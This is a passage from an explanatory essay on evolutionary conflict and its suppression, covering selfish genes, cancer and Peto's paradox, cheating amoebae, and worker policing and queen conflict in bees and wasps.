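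Restorers and suppressors each deal with a particular selfish gene. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, observe that most ways of resolving conflict are similarly specific and leave its source in place. A cell that silences one piece of self-copying DNA still has many others. Fair meiosis and inheritance from one parent are broader, since they remove the advantage of whole classes of variants, including future ones. Bourke argues that the first many-celled bodies could start free of conflict partly because their single-celled ancestors already had drivers and mitochondria under control. He also warns that any transition can introduce a new conflict. A rule that settles an old conflict can do the same. Inheritance through mothers made the success of mitochondria depend on daughters and not on sons, and plants have since evolved restorers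 against one sterility gene after another.

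## Cells in bodies: why cancer is rare and what it shows

Maternal inheritance keeps the mitochondria in one animal nearly identical. The animal's cells are also nearly identical genetically, because they all descend from one fertilized egg. It therefore makes almost no genetic difference which of them become eggs or sperm. The cells of the first multicellular bodies were even more alike. Bourke points out that these bodies were small, so every cell was only a few divisions away from the founding cell, and mutations were too rare to create potential conflict.

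As a body grows, its cells stop being genetically identical, because any division can miscopy some DNA and a human body has trillions of cells. Suppose a mutation makes one skin cell divide when it should rest. The eggs or sperm lack the mutation, so the skin cell's relatedness to them is 0 at that spot in the genome, although it is still 1 nearly everywhere else. The mutation can multiply only inside this body, and it will do so even if that kills the body. In the Price equation, the body is now a group of varying cells, and the within-group term is no longer zero.

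The single-cell bottleneck protects the next generation from mutant cells that exploit cooperative ones. A body founded by a normal cell doesn't inherit the mutation, and if a mutant founds the body, every cell in it is a mutant, so there are no cooperative cells to exploit. Experiments on organisms that form bodies without this bottleneck show what it prevents.

### Bodies that form by gathering

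The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, some 10,000 cells crawl together into a slug, which moves to a suitable spot and turns into a fruiting body. About 20% of the cells die to form a stalk, and the other 80% become spores on top of it. Cells from different clones can join the same slug, so a clone gains if it cheats, as biologists call it, by getting more than its share of cells into the spores and leaving the stalk to others.

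In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues published an experiment on the effects of low relatedness. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. All 24 lines came from one clone, so cheating could arise only by new mutation. In each round the experimenters spread a million thoroughly mixed spores on a plate, let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies, then collected and remixed the new spores. Because of the mixing, a cell with a new mutation nearly always had neighbours without it.

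After 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations, the experimenters tested each line in mixtures with its ancestor. In 19 of the 24 lines (18 in slides by Strassmann), the descendants cheated. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in the worst line 69% could not. The more of these clones a mixture contained, the fewer spores it produced.

To test whether clones that cannot fruit had spread simply because they were better at eating bacteria, Walker and colleagues grew lines in which the multicellular stage never took place. The non-fruiting mutants hardly increased in these lines, so most of their advantage must come from the multicellular stage, probably because they cheat.

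In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) directly compared high and low relatedness in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. They let two variants evolve, one that could fuse with other individuals (low relatedness) and one that could not (high relatedness). Cooperation declined in all the lines that could fuse, and their spore yield fell threefold on average. The lines that could not fuse stayed cooperative.

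Relatedness can also affect the outcome for reasons other than cheating. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild *Dictyostelium* strains. One strain took over all twelve populations at high relatedness, while three strains predominated in all twelve at low relatedness. They found that cheating did not explain the difference.

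Wild amoebae seem to be safe from the worst cheaters, those that cannot fruit by themselves. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) reports that Strassmann and Queller had sampled more than 2,000 wild clones without finding one. Wild fruiting bodies consist of close kin or even a single clone. To learn how often such cheaters arise, the researchers let 90 lines collect mutations for almost a thousand generations each. They started every new plate from an amoeba picked at random, so that selection could not remove harmful mutations. No line lost the ability to fruit in a total of about 90,000 generations, so the true rate is probably below one in 30,000 per generation.

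The researchers calculated from this limit that the descendants of one amoeba could divide for 100 generations or more before cheating became a problem. A hundred doublings would produce about 10³⁰ cells, far more than a whale has. But animals keep renewing their tissues after they stop growing. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, uses an estimate of 73 divisions a year for the stem cells of the human large intestine. At that rate, they would pass 100 generations before a child's second birthday. Mutant cells can still kill a body before it reproduces, even though the bottleneck keeps them from exploiting the next one.

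### How bodies restrain mutant cells

Some animals set aside their germline, the future eggs and sperm, early in development. When they do, a mutant cell elsewhere in the body cannot pass into the next generation, however fast it multiplies. Buss thought early separation evolved for this reason, and Michod develops the idea with models in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*. In these models, the cells of a growing group either cooperate or defect, and mutation produces new defectors. A second gene alters how the group develops, for instance by setting a germline aside or making cells police one another. The models show when such a gene can spread by reducing selection among the cells.

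Another version of the argument, which Bourke attributes to Reeve and Jeanne, starts from mutation rates. If one line of cells mutates less than the rest, the other cells are on average more closely related to that line than to each other. Their genes therefore do best if that line does the reproducing. This could have mattered only once bodies were large enough for their cells to differ genetically.

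A simpler explanation for the early separation of germ cells doesn't involve conflict between cells. Germ cells that separate early can divide fewer times, so fewer mutations of any kind reach the offspring. This is an advantage even if no mutant cell ever outgrows its neighbours. Both explanations predict a germline that separates early and mutates little, so finding one does not favour either explanation. However, a large, complex body is possible without an early-separating germline, since plants have such bodies.

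The other mechanisms protect the body during its own lifetime. Cells have several overlapping checks on division, some of which make a cell die or stop dividing permanently when it starts to multiply abnormally. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, also limit division because they shorten each time a cell divides. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild them, but according to *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025), rodent species that weigh more than 10 kg repress it in their body cells, which eventually stop dividing. Nunney cites a comparison of 15 rodent species in which this repression increased with body size. This pattern would be expected if the limit evolved to prevent cancer, since a larger body has more cells that could become cancerous.

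Programmed cell death removes cells that are infected, malformed or no longer needed. DNA damage can trigger it through p53, the protein encoded by the gene TP53. Single-celled organisms have similar machinery, mostly as a defence against infection, so multicellular organisms probably adapted machinery that already existed. Because the cells in a body are near-clones, a cell's death barely reduces its genes' chance of being passed on, and it may protect the copies in the germline.

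Tissue structure also helps prevent cancer. At the bottom of the small pits in the intestine's lining, stem cells continually replace one another at random, so a mutant can disappear by chance even if it divides a little faster. Signals from neighbouring cells also influence whether a cell divides. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) cites numerous studies in which cancer cells behaved normally again in normal tissue, although their genetic defects remained.

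Unlike free-living cells, cells in a tissue cannot move away from a cheater. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, suggest that this is why bodies evolved complex systems for finding and removing cheating cells where they are, including the immune system. The immune system's protection is imperfect, because the inflammation it causes often helps tumours grow.

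### What cancer cells stop doing

A tumour develops when these restraints fail. In the usual account, this happens through natural selection among cells. A mutation lets one cell outgrow its neighbours, and the more descendants it has, the more likely one of them is to acquire the next mutation. This repeats until some cells can invade other tissues.

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) asked in *Cancer across the tree of life* which kinds of cooperation break down as cancer develops. They listed five functions that a complex body needs from its cells. Maley and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, have since added a sixth, staying in place.

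| Function | In a healthy body | In cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in dividing | Most cells divide only when signals call for it | Cells divide without limit |
| Controlled death | Damaged and surplus cells die | They survive |
| Division of labour | Cells specialize | Cells lose their specialized form or never acquire it |
| Sharing of resources | Blood vessels supply all tissues | Tumours make new vessels grow towards them |
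| Upkeep of the surroundings | Cells maintain the material between them and clear waste | Cells break the material down and acidify it |
| Staying in place | Cells remain in their own tissue | Cells invade and spread |

Aktipis and colleagues searched published reports for cancers and similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae, in which complex bodies evolved independently. They found failures in the division of labour, visible as disorganized masses of unspecialized cells, in every form of multicellular life, while other failures varied more between groups. They define cheating as any breach of the shared rules that gives a cell an advantage, whether or not the cell evolved to cheat.

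### Large animals and Peto's paradox

If all cells ran the same risk of becoming malignant, large animals could hardly exist. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, gives the arithmetic. When each cell becomes malignant with probability p over some period, an animal with C cells develops at least one cancer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^C

If p is one in a million, the probability is 1% for an animal with 10,000 cells, 63% for one with a million and 95% for one with three million. Peto's paradox, which the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in 1977, is that humans have about a thousand times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer.

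Many later writers took the paradox to mean that cancer and body size are unrelated across species. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, tested this claim with post-mortem data on 263 species and found that larger species do have more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto's point was about how large the increase should be, and Simons agrees.

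By Simons's reading, the share of animals with a malignant tumour rises only from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If the risk per cell stayed the same, a species 100 times heavier than one with a 2.5% rate would have a rate of 92%. For the rate to reach only 7% with 3,000 times as many cells, the risk per cell has to be about 1,000 times lower, and this ignores the longer lives of large animals. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger, so the dispute is largely about what to call a paradox.

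The data are rough. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, a survey of 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species, found benign or malignant tumours in 63% of ferrets and fewer than 1.3% of common porpoises. *The duality of microchimerism and cancer in parous women* cites an average malignant tumour rate in mammals of 9.8% from one dataset and 4% from another. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several zoo datasets and found that heavier mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, though both estimates had wide margins of error. When fewer than 25 animals are examined, a true rate of 10% is hard to tell from zero.

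Within a species, cancer risk rises with size, as the simple theory predicts. Large dogs get more cancer than small dogs, and tall people get more than short people. This suggests that large species evolved their low risk per cell, rather than getting it automatically by being large.

Nunney calculates how much protection an elephant needs. In the standard model a cell becomes cancerous once it has collected M particular mutations, and the risk of a given cancer is roughly

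p = C(ukT)^M

where C is now the number of stem cells in the tissue, u the mutation rate per division, k the number of divisions a year and T the length of reproductive life in years. The formula holds while p is small. Elephants probably descend from an animal the size of a rock hyrax, which weighs about 3 kg and reproduces until about the age of 11. An African elephant weighs some 1,300 times as much and reproduces until about 65. For cancer of the large intestine Nunney sets M at 4. The greater number of cells then multiplies the risk by 1,300 and the longer life multiplies it by about 1,200, or 1.6 million in all. Even if the hyrax's risk is only 0.1%, an elephant with a hyrax's defences would be practically certain to get the disease.

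Either a mutation rate 36 times lower or a rise of 3.6 in M, the number of mutations a cancer needs, would cancel the increase. Each extra mutation needed cuts the risk about fiftyfold. Cells have two copies of most genes, so 3.6 mutations correspond to about two extra genes that suppress tumours. For liver cancer, where M is 2, the mutation rate would have to fall more than 200-fold, or M would have to rise by about one. Adding suppressor genes therefore looks easier than lowering the mutation rate.

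Elephants seem to have taken this route. They have 20 copies of the gene TP53, 19 of which are retrogenes, meaning copies made from the original gene's RNA. *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size* reports that the copies accumulated as elephants' ancestors evolved larger bodies, and that the cells of living elephants are extremely sensitive to DNA damage. The paper suggests that the extra copies helped make such large bodies possible.

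Nunney doubts that selection spread most of the elephant's TP53 retrogenes. The normal elephant protein is 390 amino acids long. The retrogene from which all the others descend encoded only 157 before it began to multiply, and 14 of the 19 copies now encode 88 or fewer. They accumulated in a pattern that fits chance duplication. One or a few copies may be useful, and *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that one of them can trigger cell death. The elephant's total of 20 TP53 copies is therefore poor evidence of how strongly selection has acted against cancer in elephants.

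Elephants' cancer rates are also less remarkable than their reputation suggests. The study of retrogene 9 cites a survey that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but a survey that small would find none about one time in twenty even if the true rate were 8%. For Asian elephants, Compton and colleagues cite estimates from 0.4% to 14.6%. Butler and colleagues estimate that Asian elephants get cancer at the rate expected for an animal a tenth of their size, such as a tiger. Other large animals have evolved other defences. Paniagua and Joyce (2026) write in *Insights into a long life without cancer* that bowhead whales owe much of their resistance to unusually good DNA repair.

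### Whether cancer is a conflict between levels

Bertolaso and Dieli question how far natural selection explains cancer. Cells in a body meet the minimal conditions for a Darwinian population because they vary, reproduce and pass on traits that affect how much they reproduce. But how much a cancer cell multiplies depends more on its position and nutrient supply than on traits it can pass on. Many apparent adaptations of tumours also take only a single step. Melanomas can resist the drug vemurafenib after losing a few segments of one gene, and tumours obtain blood vessels through signals that healthy tissue already uses.

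On this view, cancer is better described as a breakdown. Bertolaso and Dieli discuss a theory that cells multiply by default and that tumours arise when tissue structure no longer restrains them, with or without mutations. This theory fits the studies in which normal tissue restrained cancer cells, but it fits less well with the evidence that some cancer-promoting mutations spread by selection even in healthy tissue. Bertolaso and Dieli accept that selection may become important late in the disease, when tumour cells are numerous and compete for oxygen, glucose and space.

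The short life of tumours is a further difficulty for the conflict view. Most tumours die with their host, and the next host's tumour has to start again from a normal cell. The t haplotype in mice has had more than a million years to accumulate the inversions that hold its poison and antidote together, whereas a tumour has years at most. Bodies, by contrast, inherit defences that can improve over many generations. This imbalance is probably a large part of why cancer is rare during animals' reproductive years.

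Bourke still counts ordinary cancer as conflict, because the tumour's mutations are absent from the eggs and sperm. Such a conflict can do serious damage within one lifetime, and can favour bodies that are able to prevent it. Bourke also warns against judging only by the lineages that survived, because any lineage whose cells regularly overwhelmed the body would have died out.

The reply succeeds if one measures a tumour's interests by its growth within one body. Over many generations those interests are harder to define, since a mutation in a liver cell leaves no lasting descendants whether or not it makes the cell cancerous. A meiotic driver, by contrast, gains copies in the next generation by harming the organism. Cancer is therefore a conflict between levels in a weaker sense than meiotic drive. Mutation or damaged tissue starts it, selection among cells can make it worse, and the death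 of the host ends that selection.

A few cancers have escaped this limit. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses a venereal tumour of dogs, a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils and several cancers of marine bivalves such as clams. The tumour cells pass from one animal to the next and keep dividing there. Each lineage began in a single animal and has outlived it, collecting mutations and undergoing selection over many generations. Rainey counts these lineages as genuine Darwinian populations. Like parasites, they reproduce without depending on their host's eggs or sperm, so part and whole are in lasting conflict. But a cell lineage that breaks away need not stay in conflict with the group it came from. In some experiments with bacteria, cheating cells became the means by which whole groups reproduced.

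## Workers in insect colonies: who lays the eggs

A colony of ants, bees or wasps typically starts from one queen, much as a body starts from one cell. But the queen has mated, so each worker has a different mix of her parents' genes. The members of a colony can therefore have conflicting interests from the start, whereas conflict between the cells of a body arises from new mutations. In most species the workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries and can still have sons, because unfertilized eggs develop into males.

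### A worker's sons, brothers and nephews

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilized eggs become females, which have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Unfertilized eggs become males, which have a single set, from their mother, and no father. Biologists call this haplodiploid inheritance. A worker's relatedness to a male is the probability that he has a copy, by descent, of any given gene in the worker.

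A worker passes half her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. The queen's sons are the worker's brothers. Half of the worker's genes came from the queen, and each of those had an even chance of also reaching a given brother, so her relatedness to him is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her brother inherits no genes from her father.

Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on whether the two workers have the same father. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are identical. Two of his daughters share everything they got from him and on average half of what they got from the queen, which makes their relatedness 0.75. Workers with different fathers have a relatedness of 0.25. If the queen has mated with n males and each fathers an equal share of the workers, the average relatedness between workers is 0.25 + 0.5/n. A worker passes on half her genes to a son, so the average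 relatedness to another worker's son is

0.125 + 0.25/n

| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker would gain most from laying the male eggs herself, however often the queen has mated. But in a colony of thousands, nearly all the male eggs she comes across belong to the queen or to other workers. If the queen mated with one male, other workers' sons pass on more of the worker's genes than the queen's sons do. With two mates there is no difference. With more than two, the queen's sons pass on more of her genes, so on relatedness alone workers should police one another, for instance by eating each other's eggs.

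Colony efficiency can favour policing even when the queen has mated only once. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, point out that laying workers spend time laying eggs and fighting over rank when they could be finding food, and that together they may lay more male eggs than the colony can rear. The gain from policing need not be large. Suppose a colony with a once-mated queen raises equal numbers of young queens and males, in a population where most males are queens' sons. A worker's relatedness to one young queen and one male adds up to 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125 if the male is another worker's son, and to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 if he is the queen's. Policing is then favoured if it raises the colony's output by more than 12.5%, or by more than 2.5% if workers would otherwise have produced only a fifth of the males.

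### Egg-eating in the honeybee

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so workers should favour the queen's eggs. In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested this by placing male eggs in colonies that had a queen. Some came from queens and others from workers in queenless colonies. In 24 trials with 20 colonies, 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%) remained after a day, compared with 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) (compiled in Wenseleers and Ratnieks 2006).

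More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, so the useful measure is relative survival. A worker-laid egg was 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid one. In other honeybee trials lasting three days, 80% of queen-laid eggs and 2% of worker-laid eggs survived, a similar relative survival of 2.5%.

Workers also lay eggs in unmanipulated colonies. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to identify their eggs and estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in colonies with a queen. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays them, and about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Constant egg-eating keeps workers' sons this rare, so the conflict over males is actual as well as potential.

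Some researchers have suggested that the workers are only removing eggs that would never hatch. Studies comparing hatching rates have had conflicting results on whether worker-laid eggs are less viable, but two other observations count against the idea. Honeybee workers do not remove dead queen-laid eggs in the same way, and a queenless colony usually rears a large batch of workers' sons before the colony dies out.

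### How many workers would lay without policing

If one worker in 10,000 lays eggs, the other 9,999 are showing great restraint. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, ask how much of it relatedness can explain. Suppose a colony has e laying workers, who do no other work, and w workers who do not lay. When one more worker starts to lay, she replaces some of the males in the colony with her own sons, a gain proportional to (r_s − r_m)/e. The colony loses 1/w of its labour and raises fewer young queens and males, a loss proportional to (r_f + r_m)/w. Here r_s is her relatedness to her sons, r_m to the average male the colony rears and r_f to the young queens. Gain and loss balance when the share of workers that lay is

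e / (e + w) = (r_s − r_m) / (r_s + r_f)

Without policing, most males in a large colony would be workers' sons. A male's genes would then reach the next generation of males through his worker daughters as well as through young queens, which doubles the value of a male relative to a female. On this scale, a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 1, and her relatedness to other workers' sons equals her relatedness to her sisters, r. The share of workers that lay eggs simplifies to (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is 14% when the queen has mated once, 33% when she has mated twice and 54% when she has mated ten times, as in the honeybee.

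So family ties alone should keep many workers from laying eggs, but far from all. Queenless honeybee colonies, where policing stops, come much closer to the calculated share of laying workers. A month after researchers removed the queen, 36% of the workers had active ovaries.

Policing closes the gap by reducing the benefit of laying. A worker that lays still does no other work, but hardly any of her sons survive. Over many generations, selection therefore favours workers that do not try to lay, although each would gain from laying if the others let her eggs live. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call this acquiescence.

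### Ten species compared

If this account is right, species with better policing should have fewer laying workers. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this prediction in the honeybee and nine wasps, the only species for which all the necessary data existed. They measured policing either by how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones, as in the honeybee trials, or by comparing the workers' share of male eggs with their share of adult males. Researchers dissected workers and counted as laying those with an egg at least half the size of a mature one.

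| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Laying workers, queen present | Laying workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 8% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% |
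| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing (a correlation of −0.94). The paper wasp is an extreme case, but the pattern is much the same in the other nine species without it. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid in species whose workers were more closely related (0.82), the opposite of what voluntary restraint would produce. In queenless colonies, higher relatedness went with fewer laying workers (−0.79). The conclusions held when the researchers allowed for similarities between related species. Relatedness makes workers more restrained, but this is visible only when policing is absent. When the queen is alive, low relatedness favours strict policing, which outweighs the effect of relatedness on restraint.

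Ten species are a small sample, and the comparison does not rule out a third factor that affects both policing and laying. The last two columns also show that in the Norwegian, Saxon and paper wasps, about as many workers laid eggs with a queen as without one, even though policing in the Norwegian wasp was 94% effective. Policing reduces the number of workers' sons in these species but does not seem to have discouraged workers from laying. The best evidence for acquiescence comes from the honeybee and from the common and German wasps, where the number of laying workers rises at least twentyfold once the queen is gone.

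### Relatedness or efficiency

Researchers disagree more about why workers police each other than about whether they do. Hammond and Keller compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that are workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness alone predicts that workers would produce many of the males. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of them. Hammond and Keller concluded that the harm worker reproduction does to the colony matters more than the relatedness theory had assumed.

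Ratnieks and Wenseleers answer with larger samples. Across 90 species, workers' sons averaged 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true. Policing by workers was also more common in the first group. This is good evidence that relatedness has an effect, though Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation remains unexplained.

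Colonies of the same species can differ in how often their queens mated, which allows a closer test of the relatedness theory. In the Saxon wasp, workers police only where the queen has mated with several males, as the theory predicts. Hammond and Keller list four ant species that do not fit this prediction. In three of them, workers adjust the colony's sex ratio according to relatedness, so they must be able to detect relatedness, but they do not use it to decide whose sons to rear.

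Relatedness cannot explain policing in the European hornet. Its queens usually mate once, yet in one set of trials 46 of 72 queen-laid eggs survived for 16 hours, compared with 1 of 79 worker-laid eggs. Some egg-eating may have begun for reasons unrelated to reproduction. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* eat worker-laid eggs, although their queens mate once and workers seldom lay until about two months after losing a queen. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that workers may destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar, which would also keep them from mistaking their own brood for food.

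### Surplus queens in *Melipona*

Workers can police only what they have some control over. Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens because they build the large cells and supply the rich diet that queens need. Only about 0.01% of female honeybees become queens, enough for the few swarms that found new colonies each year.

The females themselves would gain from a much higher rate, since each is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters'. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give the share of females that should develop as queens, if each could determine her own caste, as

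(1 − r_f) / (1 + r_m)

where r_f is relatedness to sisters and r_m relatedness to males. This gives 56% for honeybees, and 20% for a species whose queens mate once and produce all the males.

In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, workers lack this control. Queens are no larger than workers and grow up in identical closed cells, so workers cannot starve a larva into becoming a worker. A colony needs one or two new queens a year, but many more develop, and workers kill most of them soon after they emerge. The surplus queens neither work nor found colonies, so the food used to raise them is wasted.

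The older formula predicted that 14 to 20% of females would become queens, depending on who produces the males. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* reports an average of 8.4% in eight species and 9.7% in a larger set of 21, and its revised model predicts 10%. The older prediction was too high mainly because surplus queens reduce the production of swarms about twice as much as researchers had assumed. Selection on the larvae limits this surplus only to the point where a larva's own gain from becoming a queen equals her loss from the colony producing fewer swarms.

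The close match between the revised model and the observed numbers suggests that conflict is the main reason colonies produce so many unmated queens. *Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)* describes these queens as a reserve in case the old queen dies. They may well serve as one, and workers sometimes imprison them instead of killing them, but a reserve would hardly need to be a tenth of all females.

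In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, workers do build special queen cells, but 0.6% of the larvae in ordinary cells become miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens that colonies rear but head only 22% of colonies. This low success rate probably explains why so few larvae develop this way.

### A honeybee clone that invades colonies

In most honeybee subspecies, an unmated worker can have only sons, but workers of the Cape honeybee of southern South Africa can have daughters. Two nuclei fuse in their unfertilized eggs and restore the double set of chromosomes, so the eggs develop into females. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, this happens in over 99% of the eggs that Cape workers lay and in under 1% in other subspecies. A Cape worker can therefore found a line of daughters that are nearly her clones,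 and the daughters can do the same.

Some Cape honey bee workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Their ovaries become active, and they produce a scent like a queen's. Their hosts do not eat their eggs, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. The host queen disappears, the invaders' offspring take over, and the colony eventually dies.

Such invasions have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that all the invaders in the host's range belong to one clone, which descends from a single worker and covered about 275,000 square kilometres by 2019. The clone has outlived the colonies it destroys, as the contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils have outlived their hosts. Between-group selection cannot hold back the Cape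 clone because its workers move to another colony, whereas workers that could not leave would die with the colony they ruined. Policing fails too, because it depends on telling a worker's egg from a queen's.

Workers of other species also avoid policing, with less drastic results. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee queens eat their workers' eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

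### Whether conflict came before castes

These cases all come from species that already have separate queens and workers, so they do not settle whether conflict had to be suppressed for such castes to evolve. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues in *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution* (2022) that it did not have to be, because there was hardly any conflict to suppress.

Bourke argues that colonies with castes evolved where a female mated with only one male, either pairing with him for life or storing his sperm and never mating again. A daughter was then as closely related to her siblings, counting sisters (0.75) and brothers (0.25) equally, as to her own offspring (0.5). Under Hamilton's rule, helping then spreads if it adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring the helper gives up. If that advantage lasts for many generations, daughters can evolve into a permanent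 worker caste that never mates. Boomsma also requires that the colony be closed, meaning that no genes enter after the founding pair. Policing came later, along with multiple mating, so it affected only the further development of colonies that were already new individuals.

The history of mating supports much of this. In 2008 Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues concluded from the family tree of ants, bees and wasps that queens of the ancestral colonies mated with one male. Honeybee queens therefore evolved to mate with many males later, and any policing that depends on multiple mating also came later. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who stress coercion in living colonies, also find little evidence that coercion gave rise to such colonies. Queens and workers coerce one another in many small, simple societies, but these societies are tens of millions of years old and may have acquired the behaviour after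 they became social. And if parents could easily force their young to help, colonies with workers should be more common than they are.

Bourke accepts the argument for multicellular organisms, whose first cells were clones. He replies that in a family, equal relatedness to siblings and offspring removes the conflict over one decision but not over two others.

| Decision for a daughter | What she chooses between | Conflict with the rest of the colony |
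|---|---|---|
| Help, or leave and breed | Siblings (0.5) or own offspring (0.5) | None |
| Develop as a worker or as a queen | Another female's offspring (0.25 or 0.375) or her own (0.5) | Yes, because the queen and the adult workers have no such preference for one larva over another |
| Give up or keep the ability to replace the queen | Siblings (0.5) or own offspring (0.5) | Yes, because the queen would get grandoffspring (0.25) in place of offspring (0.5), and other workers nieces and nephews (0.25 or 0.375) in place of siblings (0.5) |

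Where the table gives two values, 0.25 applies to termites, in which males and females both have two parents, and 0.375 applies to ants, bees and wasps. In a clone, every number in the table would be 1.

Conflict over the second decision may often have remained only potential, because the adults that feed the larvae can control the outcome. Bourke emphasizes the third decision most. The first colonies were small, so a worker had few rivals, and a queen was more likely to die or lose her fertility while her workers were still alive. A worker who could still mate might inherit the nest, and selection would have preserved that ability until colonies grew too large for her to have a realistic chance of inheriting.

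A worker can replace the queen only if she can mate with an outside male, which she could not do in Boomsma's closed colonies. The disagreement is therefore about whether the ancestors of today's castes lived in closed colonies. Boomsma predicts that no lineage with castes descends from an open society, and Bourke grants that the family trees give this some support. However, females of many solitary bees and wasps mate near their nests, and workers often replace the queen in living societies without physical castes. Workers of bumblebees and of some wasps still have the organ that stores sperm, although they no longer mate. This suggests that workers lost the parts of a queen's anatomy one at a time, whereas Boomsma proposes that whole cohorts of daughters became committed workers at once. All of this evidence is indirect, so it makes early conflict over the queen's position plausible but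 does not show that any ancestor of the honeybee went through it.

There is better evidence for conflict after castes existed. Boomsma argues that conflict inside a closed colony affects how members divide resources but not how much they gather, so it does not threaten the colony as an individual. *Melipona* is a counterexample, because each surplus queen means one fewer worker and the colony produces fewer swarms. Bourke adds that workers with a chance to lay eggs may work less, and that some bumblebee workers leave to produce sons in other colonies. He also cites research on a wasp whose workers kill their queen more often when they are closely related to each other. Lifetime monogamy makes that conflict worse, because full sisters gain more from rearing each other's sons than from rearing the queen's.

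Conflict suppression may also have helped to complete the transition. Boomsma's condition for a worker caste is that helping is beneficial generation after generation, which is unlikely if it depends on a changeable environment. Bourke suggests that colonies with less conflict grew larger, and that in larger colonies any single worker had less chance of replacing the queen, which reduced conflict further. Changes within the colony would then have increased the benefit of helping. Similarly, a comparison of 138 species, summarized by Ågren and colleagues, found that organisms that set their germline aside early have more types of cell, mostly because of the pattern in animals, whereas a single-cell bottleneck made no difference. However, an early germline also reduces mutation, so reduced conflict may not be the reason.

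### How much depends on enforcement

Ågren, Davies and Foster argue more broadly in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (2019) that cooperation at every level of life often relies on mechanisms that stop parts from acting selfishly, and that biologists have underrated these mechanisms. Suppressors of selfish genes, defences against cancer and policing in insects would all be examples.

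Punishment also discourages cheating between species, where relatedness is zero. Soybean plants cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to fix nitrogen. Small reef fish called cleaners eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite off mucus instead. The larger fish chase them when they do, and the cleaners then take less mucus. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that the punisher in such cases usually benefits directly, whereas a policing bee benefits through her relatives.

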